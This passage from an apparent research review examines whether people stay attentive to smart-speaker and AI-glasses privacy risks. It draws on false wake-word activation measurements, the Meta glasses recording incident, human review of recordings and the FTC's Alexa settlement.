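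How much a label should say is also in dispute. A minimal label has a trust mark, which shows that a product has met some standard, and a code that buyers can scan for details. In *Internet of Things Security and Privacy Labels Should Empower Consumers*, Cranor, Agarwal and Emami-Naeini argued, after a study with 518 people, that the package should also state the most relevant security and privacy facts. A mark alone could raise Maria's trust in a speaker without telling her how long the company keeps her recordings. She would have reason to trust whatever the standard covered, but might easily extend that trust to things it didn't cover.

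Labels are least useful for someone who has owned a device for years. Maria would have seen the label once, in the shop, before throwing away the box, and Ruth would never have seen it. A printed label also can't change when the company updates its software or withdraws a privacy setting, as Amazon did in 2025. Seymour and colleagues raised a similar objection when they designed Aretha, which could show changes in network traffic as they happened.

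### When a protective tool lets people relax

People may pay less attention because a tool is protecting them. In *A Two-Week In-the-Wild Study of Screen Filters and Camera Sliders*, Tjeldflaat, Romare and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people in Bergen, mostly students in their early twenties, a film that makes a phone screen hard to read from the side and a plastic cover that slides over the front camera.

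After two weeks, people covered their screens with a hand less often and were less likely to avoid using their phones in public. Both changes were large, at about 1.1 standard deviations. The share who avoided video calls in public fell from 82% to 41%, and for dating apps it fell from 55% to 27%. In interviews, nine people said they had dropped habits such as dimming the screen or turning their bodies to hide it.

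People can take fewer precautions without becoming less vigilant. In the questionnaire, people's awareness of who could see their screens stayed about the same, and 17 of the 22 interviewees said they had become more aware. They may have stopped covering the screen because the film already hid it. It would be equally reasonable for Tom to stop moving private conversations upstairs after unplugging the speaker.

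Other participants had stopped thinking about the film. One was glad that the filters did their job "without me thinking about them". This is fine as long as the film covers the risk, but it narrows the view from the left and right and does little against someone standing directly behind the user. A student who has stopped hunching over a banking app on the tram might be more exposed to people in the row behind, even if the film protects them from the next seat.

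Household tools have similar limits. If Maria sets Alexa to delete recordings after three months, the family might start discussing money in the kitchen again. But Amazon would still receive any recording from a false activation, and reviewers could hear it before it was deleted. So although the setting would limit how long recordings are kept, it could lead the family to reveal more in accidental ones.

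The tools did not reassure everyone. Three participants doubted that the film worked because they could still see their own screens from the front. They could have asked a friend to check from the side, whereas Maria has no similar way to check Amazon's servers. The camera cover was easier to trust because it visibly blocked the lens, and one participant liked being "absolutely sure" that nobody could watch through it. However, concern about unauthorised camera use did not fall significantly. The covers tended to come loose, some interfered with face unlock, and six people worried that others would think badly of them for using the tools, for example that they were paranoid.

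Tjeldflaat and colleagues left the questions about the covers' effect on behaviour out of the main results because the covers came loose. The findings about reduced guarding therefore apply mainly to the film, and to being watched by strangers in public. The study also had no control group, so taking part in a privacy study could explain some of the changes, although one would expect that to make people more careful.

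### Trust, accuracy and attention

Transparency can be meant to raise trust, make it more accurate or keep people attentive, and achieving one of these goals can make another harder. Suppose we could measure how much trust a smart speaker deserves, and the answer was 4 out of 10. Maria gives it 7 and Tom gives it 2, so they are wrong by an average of 2.5 points. An accurate explanation that both believed would move them to 4, which would eliminate the error but lower their average trust from 4.5 to 4.

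A reassuring advertisement might instead add one point to each rating. Average trust would rise to 5.5, but Maria would be wrong by 4 points and Tom by 1, so the average error would still be 2.5. A company that measured only trust would choose the advertisement. To measure accuracy, researchers have to find out what the device does and compare it with what each person believes. Khatun and colleagues came close by showing people real traffic in a field study, but they didn't record which participant had seen which report.

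Accuracy and attention can also conflict. Once Maria has checked the settings and found them acceptable, she can reasonably stop watching the speaker every evening, but she still needs to notice when the terms change. She would learn to ignore a monthly report that nearly always listed the same companies, and could easily miss a new name when one appeared.

Notices sent only when something changed would probably keep users' attention for longer. But users would then have to trust the company, because a month without a notice could mean either that nothing had changed or that the company had decided not to mention it. Combining a regular report that users could look up with a rare, distinctive alert about changes might avoid both problems, though nobody has tested this with always-on devices.

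None of these studies can show whether people stop noticing information about where their data goes. Khatun and colleagues, Cho and colleagues, and Seymour and Such each measured reactions only once. People used the film and the camera cover for two weeks, but these were tools and did not repeatedly give them information about data. The Aretha study lasted six weeks, which was long enough for some habituation, given that students in the app-store experiment rejected fewer risky apps within three weeks. However, the Aretha researchers did not measure attention to the display.

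A study could send households a monthly report on where their devices send data, for at least a year. After six months, the researchers would add a new recipient to half of the reports and show a distinctive alert to only some of those households. They could then see who opened the report, who could name the new company a day later, and who changed a setting. The new recipient would have to be real, such as a service the household had agreed to try, because a false entry would make people's trust less accurate.

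## Device measurements and public incidents

How much Tom misses by ignoring the blue ring depends on how often it lights up when nobody has called Alexa. Two research teams measured this by playing television to smart speakers for days, and published their results in 2020. Journalists and a regulator revealed other recordings that users didn't know about, as did an owner of Meta's AI glasses who found private conversations in an app in October 2026.

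### Leaving the television on

In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues put speakers from Amazon, Apple, Google and Harman Kardon in a cabinet insulated from outside noise and played them 134 hours of 12 Netflix series. The researchers used a camera to detect when a speaker lit up, logged network traffic at the router, and checked the histories that Amazon and Google keep for account holders. They counted a false activation when a speaker lit up and the subtitles within 20 seconds before or after didn't contain the wake word. They played everything twice in the United States and twice in Britain.

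The paper's best-known figure, 0.95 false activations per hour, is for the worst combination of device and series, an older Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" tested on the teen drama *Riverdale*. Over all 12 series, the worst device in the American tests was Harman Kardon's Invoke, which runs Microsoft's assistant Cortana. It activated falsely at 54 different points, each counted once whether it set off the speaker in one round or both, so its rate was between 0.2 and 0.4 per hour. People still cite a figure of 1.5 to 19 times per day, but it comes from preliminary results that Dubois and colleagues have since replaced.

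Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers, with a light sensor on each speaker's indicator. The audio was mostly television series, news and people reading aloud, but one selection came from real dinner parties. They played every 24-hour selection twice and replayed each suspicious passage ten times to confirm it. They did not count activations by words related to the wake word, such as "Alexander", which Dubois and colleagues would have counted. The table shows the results for the English wake words.

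| Wake word | False activations in 288 hours of series, news and reading | In 24 hours of dinner parties |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 197 | 1 |
| Alexa | 99 | 1 |
| Computer | 77 | 3 |
| Amazon | 57 | 10 |
| Echo | 43 | 0 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 16 | 7 |
| Hey Siri | 8 | 1 |

On these figures, a speaker that listens for "Alexa" activates falsely about once every three to six hours of continuous sound. If Maria's family had the television on near the speaker for three hours every evening, it would activate falsely 380 to 750 times in two years. Dinner conversation set off "Alexa" only once in 24 hours. One event is too few to calculate a rate, but it suggests that the television is a bigger problem for this household than the family's own talk. However, "Amazon" and Google's phrases activated falsely more often at dinner than with television.

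Ignoring the light ring is less risky if it mostly comes on when an actor in a programme says something that sounds like the wake word, such as "a lesson". But the speaker also picks up anyone talking over the programme.

### What the speaker sends

To see what happens after a false activation, Schönherr and colleagues gained full access to the software of a first-generation Echo. The speaker gave each sound a score between 0 and 1 for its resemblance to the wake word. If the score exceeded 0.57, the speaker turned on its light and started sending audio. The threshold dropped to 0.43 while it was playing music or in a call, which made accidental activations more likely. A score between 0.1 and the threshold was a "near miss", for which the speaker neither lit up nor sent anything.

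Amazon's servers then checked the audio again. If they rejected it, the speaker had already uploaded one or two seconds, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. If they also mistook it for the wake word, the upload could easily last ten seconds or more. Across the speakers, about half of the false activations got past the second check, although the share varied by wake word. Microsoft's servers let through only 8 of Cortana's 197 false activations.

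Dubois and colleagues measured how long the lights stayed on. The median was up to four seconds, depending on the device, and on Apple's HomePod one false activation in ten lasted at least ten seconds. The characters in the series spoke an average of 131 words a minute, so a device would capture about 9 words in four seconds and about 22 in ten, enough to include a diagnosis or a password.

Both teams found that the light was mostly reliable. Schönherr and colleagues confirmed that their Echo sent sound from the microphone only while its light was on. Network traffic suggested the same for every other speaker they tested except Xiaomi's, which seemed to upload some near misses without lighting up. In the tests by Dubois and colleagues, the camera footage matched the account histories for between 96.4% and 99.3% of false activations. Four times, a speaker lit up but the history had no record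 of it, and in three of these cases the network traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio. The history in the Alexa app therefore gives an owner good evidence about nearly all uploads.

Users can't easily learn which words to avoid. Dubois and colleagues found that most false activations happened in fewer than a quarter of replays of the same audio. If a user repeated a sentence to find out why the speaker's light had come on, the speaker would probably do nothing.

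The devices may also change. Some passages that had set off the Echo Dots in November 2019 no longer did so reliably in February 2020. Some decline is likely by chance, because the researchers replayed only passages that had already caused a false activation. But the drop was larger for the Echo Dots than for the other speakers, and Dubois and colleagues suspect that Amazon was adapting its wake-word detection. A speaker could therefore become more trustworthy in the same months that its owner stops monitoring it.

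### Newer measurements, and one from real homes

The television tests put smart speakers close to a loudspeaker that played speech almost constantly. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) reports on 15 Alexa speakers used in older people's homes for four weeks. The researchers recorded 15 unintended activations, an average of one per speaker. At that rate, Maria's speaker would activate falsely about 26 times in two years, instead of several hundred. The rate may have been lower because the older people watched less television or kept it further from the speaker, because Amazon had improved its software, or because the researchers missed some cases.

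*Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026), by researchers at Samsung's American research centre, still describes false activations as a persistent challenge. Its results help explain why companies tolerate them, since an assistant that answers reliably has to let some accidental recordings through. At one setting, a language model caught 55% of unintended activations but also blocked 21% of genuine requests made in difficult conditions, such as background noise. A version that learned from users' past reactions blocked only 7% of those requests but caught only 43% of the unintended activations.

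Silence is one of the reactions the Samsung system can learn from. Someone who hasn't asked for anything usually doesn't respond to the answer, so Tom's silence would be useful to the system even if he never noticed the ring.

Devices without a wake word also record people by accident. In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) studied a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people. The assistant listens when the wearer touches the screen or when it has asked the wearer a question. It failed to understand 6% to 7% of requests. After the researchers removed duplicates, 71% of the failed requests were recordings in which nobody had meant to address the watch. Some contained a radio or television, and others a remark to another person in the room.

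### The conversations in the Meta AI app

Keverenge (2026), in *Big surprise*, reported on 13 October that an owner of Ray-Ban Meta glasses had found audio recordings and transcripts of ordinary conversations in the Meta AI app. The owner said that nobody had used the wake phrase "Hey Meta" and that the option to respond without it was off. Three pairs of glasses from two generations had done the same thing. The owner said the problem began after a recent software update, but neither the owner's account nor Meta's reply established how long it had gone on.

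Meta told Keverenge that the issue "has been resolved" and that people can review and delete their voice logs at any time. TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026) treats this as an admission, and the statement does imply that something had gone wrong. But Meta didn't say what caused the fault, how many people it affected or what would happen to the recordings. Keverenge had not reproduced the fault and saw no evidence that it was widespread.

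Before that, Meta's support staff had advised the owner to turn off microphone and camera permissions, delete the voice history and disable automatic updates. The owner objected that this would disable the glasses' main functions without explaining the fault. Deleting the history would also have destroyed the owner's best evidence, and disabling automatic updates might have kept the glasses from receiving a software fix.

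The app's history seems to have mattered more than the light. The owner had sometimes seen the notification light inside the frame come on during normal conversation, but only the app showed that the glasses had saved what people said. Several other Reddit users replied that they had also seen unexplained activations. Some had apparently noticed the light and done nothing until somebody else complained, much like the webcam owners in the study by Portnoff and colleagues who assumed an unexpected light was normal.

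Meta says it deletes voice recordings within 90 days of identifying them as false activations, so an owner who seldom opened the app could have missed the evidence altogether. The other people in these conversations were even less likely to find out, because the light inside the frame faces the wearer and the history is in the wearer's account.

Some reactions were closer to resignation than alarm. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Glasses Said to Be Recording Even When They're in Sleep Mode*, quotes a Reddit user who joked that a company that makes money by invading people's privacy was invading people's privacy. The joke suggests that this user already expected as much, though it is weak evidence of what they do at home.

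The dispute has since gone to court. Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* describes a proposed class action in California by a man who says his glasses recorded several conversations without the trigger words. According to Levine's *Meta AI Glasses Lawsuit* (2026), the suit relies on the state's wiretapping law and seeks $5,000 per violation. By 27 November no court had certified the class. If the case goes ahead, Meta may have to disclose what caused the recordings and how many there were, which owners cannot find out themselves.

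### The people who listen

In April 2019, Bloomberg reported that Amazon employees and contractors listened to Alexa recordings and transcribed them to improve the assistant. Before this, few people knew about the practice, according to Carnegie Mellon's *Smart speakers & privacy choices*. The recordings had no names attached, but reviewers said they often contained sensitive details that could identify someone. Amazon replied that its staff checked only an extremely small sample.

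The Echo had been on general sale in the United States since 2015, but even a user who had watched its light ring closely for four years would have learned nothing about the reviewers from it.

Schönherr and colleagues note that many companies paused human review after the report and further stories that summer, and Amazon added a setting that let customers exclude their recordings from review. Apple stopped storing recordings unless the customer opted in. The companies' current terms show that human review has continued.

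With AI glasses, reviewers may also see what the wearer sees. TechSpot writes that in March 2026 contractors in Nairobi described watching hours of footage from Meta's glasses, including people using the bathroom, getting dressed and having sex. The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (2026) reports that on 31 August plaintiffs extended an existing class action to bystanders, alleging that footage went to Sama, a contractor in Nairobi. A wearer can easily forget to take the glasses off in private, but a partner who is filmed as a result may never have known that a stranger could see the footage.

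In December 2022, MIT Technology Review published an investigation into images that test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner had taken in 2020, including one of a woman on the toilet. Workers in Venezuela who labelled images for the data company Scale AI had shared them in private social media groups. iRobot confirmed that the images came from its robots, but said that these were development models, not products on sale, and that the testers had agreed in writing to send video. It also said it was ending its relationship with the service provider responsible for the leak.

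According to iRobot, each test robot had a bright green sticker announcing that it was recording video. A sticker is a poor recording indicator for a machine that drives around for months, because it looks the same in the kitchen as at the bathroom door. Nobody had measured whether the woman in the picture noticed the robot, so we can't tell whether habituation played a part. Testers knew about the camera, but they later told MIT Technology Review that they hadn't understood that people would look at their images. For them, ignorance explains at least part of what happened.

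### When careful users had the wrong information

In May 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that Amazon would pay $25 million to settle a complaint about its handling of children's Alexa data. The FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and of failing to remove transcripts from all of its databases when parents asked for recordings to be deleted. Amazon denied breaking the law, but the settlement required it to delete inactive child accounts and certain recordings and location data.

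The parents who had asked for deletion were attentive users who had found out about the recordings, objected and used the control that Amazon offered. They then seemed to have good reason for trust, and they couldn't have learned from anything in their homes or their app that the deletion was incomplete. Finding that out took an investigation with access to the company's records. The case also shows why researchers shouldn't treat every sceptic as resigned, since a parent who said in 2020 that the delete button didn't really delete everything would have been right.

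On 28 March 2025, Amazon withdrew local processing, which affected another careful group. The setting "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" had existed only on three Echo models, for customers in the United States who used them in English, so those who had it switched on had probably gone looking for it. Amazon announced the change by email and said that its new generative AI features relied on its servers. It moved those customers to an option under which it doesn't save their recordings after processing them. Owners who had used the old setting to keep audio in the house could no longer do so, and only Amazon could check that the recordings weren't saved.

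An email is a better cue to a policy change than a ring that looks the same before and after it. But the email reaches only the account holder, so Ruth would have kept talking in the kitchen on 29 March as she had the day before.

### Whether attention lasts

A news story may cause dishabituation, making Tom notice the ring again as a new tone in his kitchen would. If he instead starts muting the speaker because he has just learned about the reviewers, he is acting on new knowledge.

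The best public evidence of a reaction is a chart in the Carnegie Mellon report showing that American searches for "Alexa privacy" peaked in April 2019, the month of the Bloomberg report. Google's score shows each month's searches relative to the highest month, not the number of searches, and it includes searches by people who were only thinking about buying a speaker. The fall after April doesn't prove that people lost interest, because anyone who had found the right setting had no reason to search for it again.

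Figures on deletion would be more informative, but the available ones are too early to show the effect of the Bloomberg report. Malkin and colleagues surveyed owners two months before it. Carnegie Mellon cites another study, by Ammari and colleagues, in which 11% had deleted their history and 26.8% didn't know that they could, but it appeared in the same month as the report. Researchers would have had to return to the same owners that summer to see whether they had reacted, and again a year later to see whether the reaction had lasted.

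People who did react had to go through several steps to reach the setting that stops a company from saving recordings. In February 2020, according to the Carnegie Mellon report, it took five steps from a phone's home screen for Siri, six for Google and seven for Alexa. Neither the Echo nor the Google speaker could interpret the question when asked whether employees could listen. *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices* (2026) found a delay of up to 36 hours before switching off Alexa's voice history took effect. An owner who switched it off after reading the news might find a new recording the next morning, conclude that the setting was useless and give up.

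Apple's change of default protected owners without any of this effort, including those who had never heard of the reviewers and those who had been angry at first and then forgotten. Any lasting effects of incidents may come more from changes like this than from users who keep watching their devices.

Repeated scandals could also lose their effect. Dishabituation weakens when the same strong stimulus keeps returning, so a fifth story about strangers listening to recordings may get less attention than the first. This extrapolates from much simpler stimuli, and a string of scandals might instead convince people that the problem is serious. Researchers could find out which happens by surveying the same owners through several incidents.

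### Privacy fears and the market for AI glasses

Falling sales would also suggest that incidents matter. *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026), a Reuters analysis published by BNN Bloomberg, argues that privacy fears could slow the adoption of AI glasses, pins and pendants. It draws on interviews with nearly a dozen executives, analysts and legal experts, and describes the backlash as strongest against Meta's Ray-Bans. The pub chain Wetherspoon and several other British venues have restricted the glasses. TechSpot reports that Norway is considering a temporary ban in parks, on beaches and in schools.

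Much of this resistance comes from people who don't own the glasses and can't get used to them as a wearer can. Sales figures alone couldn't show whether an incident had changed existing users' trust, because a pub's ban might reduce sales even if every wearer were content, and sales might keep rising while some owners stopped using their glasses.

Companies are responding with new designs. Reuters reported that Meta was expected to unveil glasses without a camera at its September conference. These would reassure people who fear being filmed, but the problem that became public three weeks later involved only the microphone, so removing the camera would not have prevented it.

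The owner who reported that problem also illustrates how hard it is to give up a useful device. Haug and colleagues interviewed speaker owners in Germany, who said they would give up their devices only if they were directly affected. The glasses owner was directly affected, on three pairs, but wanted Meta to fix the fault without disabling the features that made the glasses useful. According to TechSpot, the owner was consulting a lawyer about a class action. This owner reacted more strongly than most, but would not have appeared in a count of people who abandoned their glasses.

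### Recordings that nobody discovers

Public incidents are a biased sample of unwanted recording, because a case becomes public only if somebody finds it. Suppose that 1,000 faults cause devices to record people by mistake. In 100 of them, the recording appears in a history that users can open, and the other 900 leave no trace that users can see. If people discover one in ten of the visible faults and one in a thousand of the hidden ones, the public will hear about roughly ten visible faults and one hidden fault. Newspaper readers would conclude that unwanted recordings nearly always appear in the history, although 90% of them do not.

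The numbers are invented, but the bias also affects comparisons between companies. Meta's app showed the owner the recordings, which led to a scandal and a lawsuit. A manufacturer that kept the same recordings without listing them might have had no scandal. Counting incidents would make the less transparent company look safer, and a user who chose its device on that basis would trust it for a bad reason.

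Laboratory tests reduce this problem because they don't depend on a user noticing something odd, but they also have gaps. Dubois and colleagues relied mainly on the devices' lights to detect activations, couldn't rule out that they had missed some, and tested new accounts for a few months at most. Such a test would miss a fault introduced by a software update in a device's third year unless somebody repeated the test after the update.
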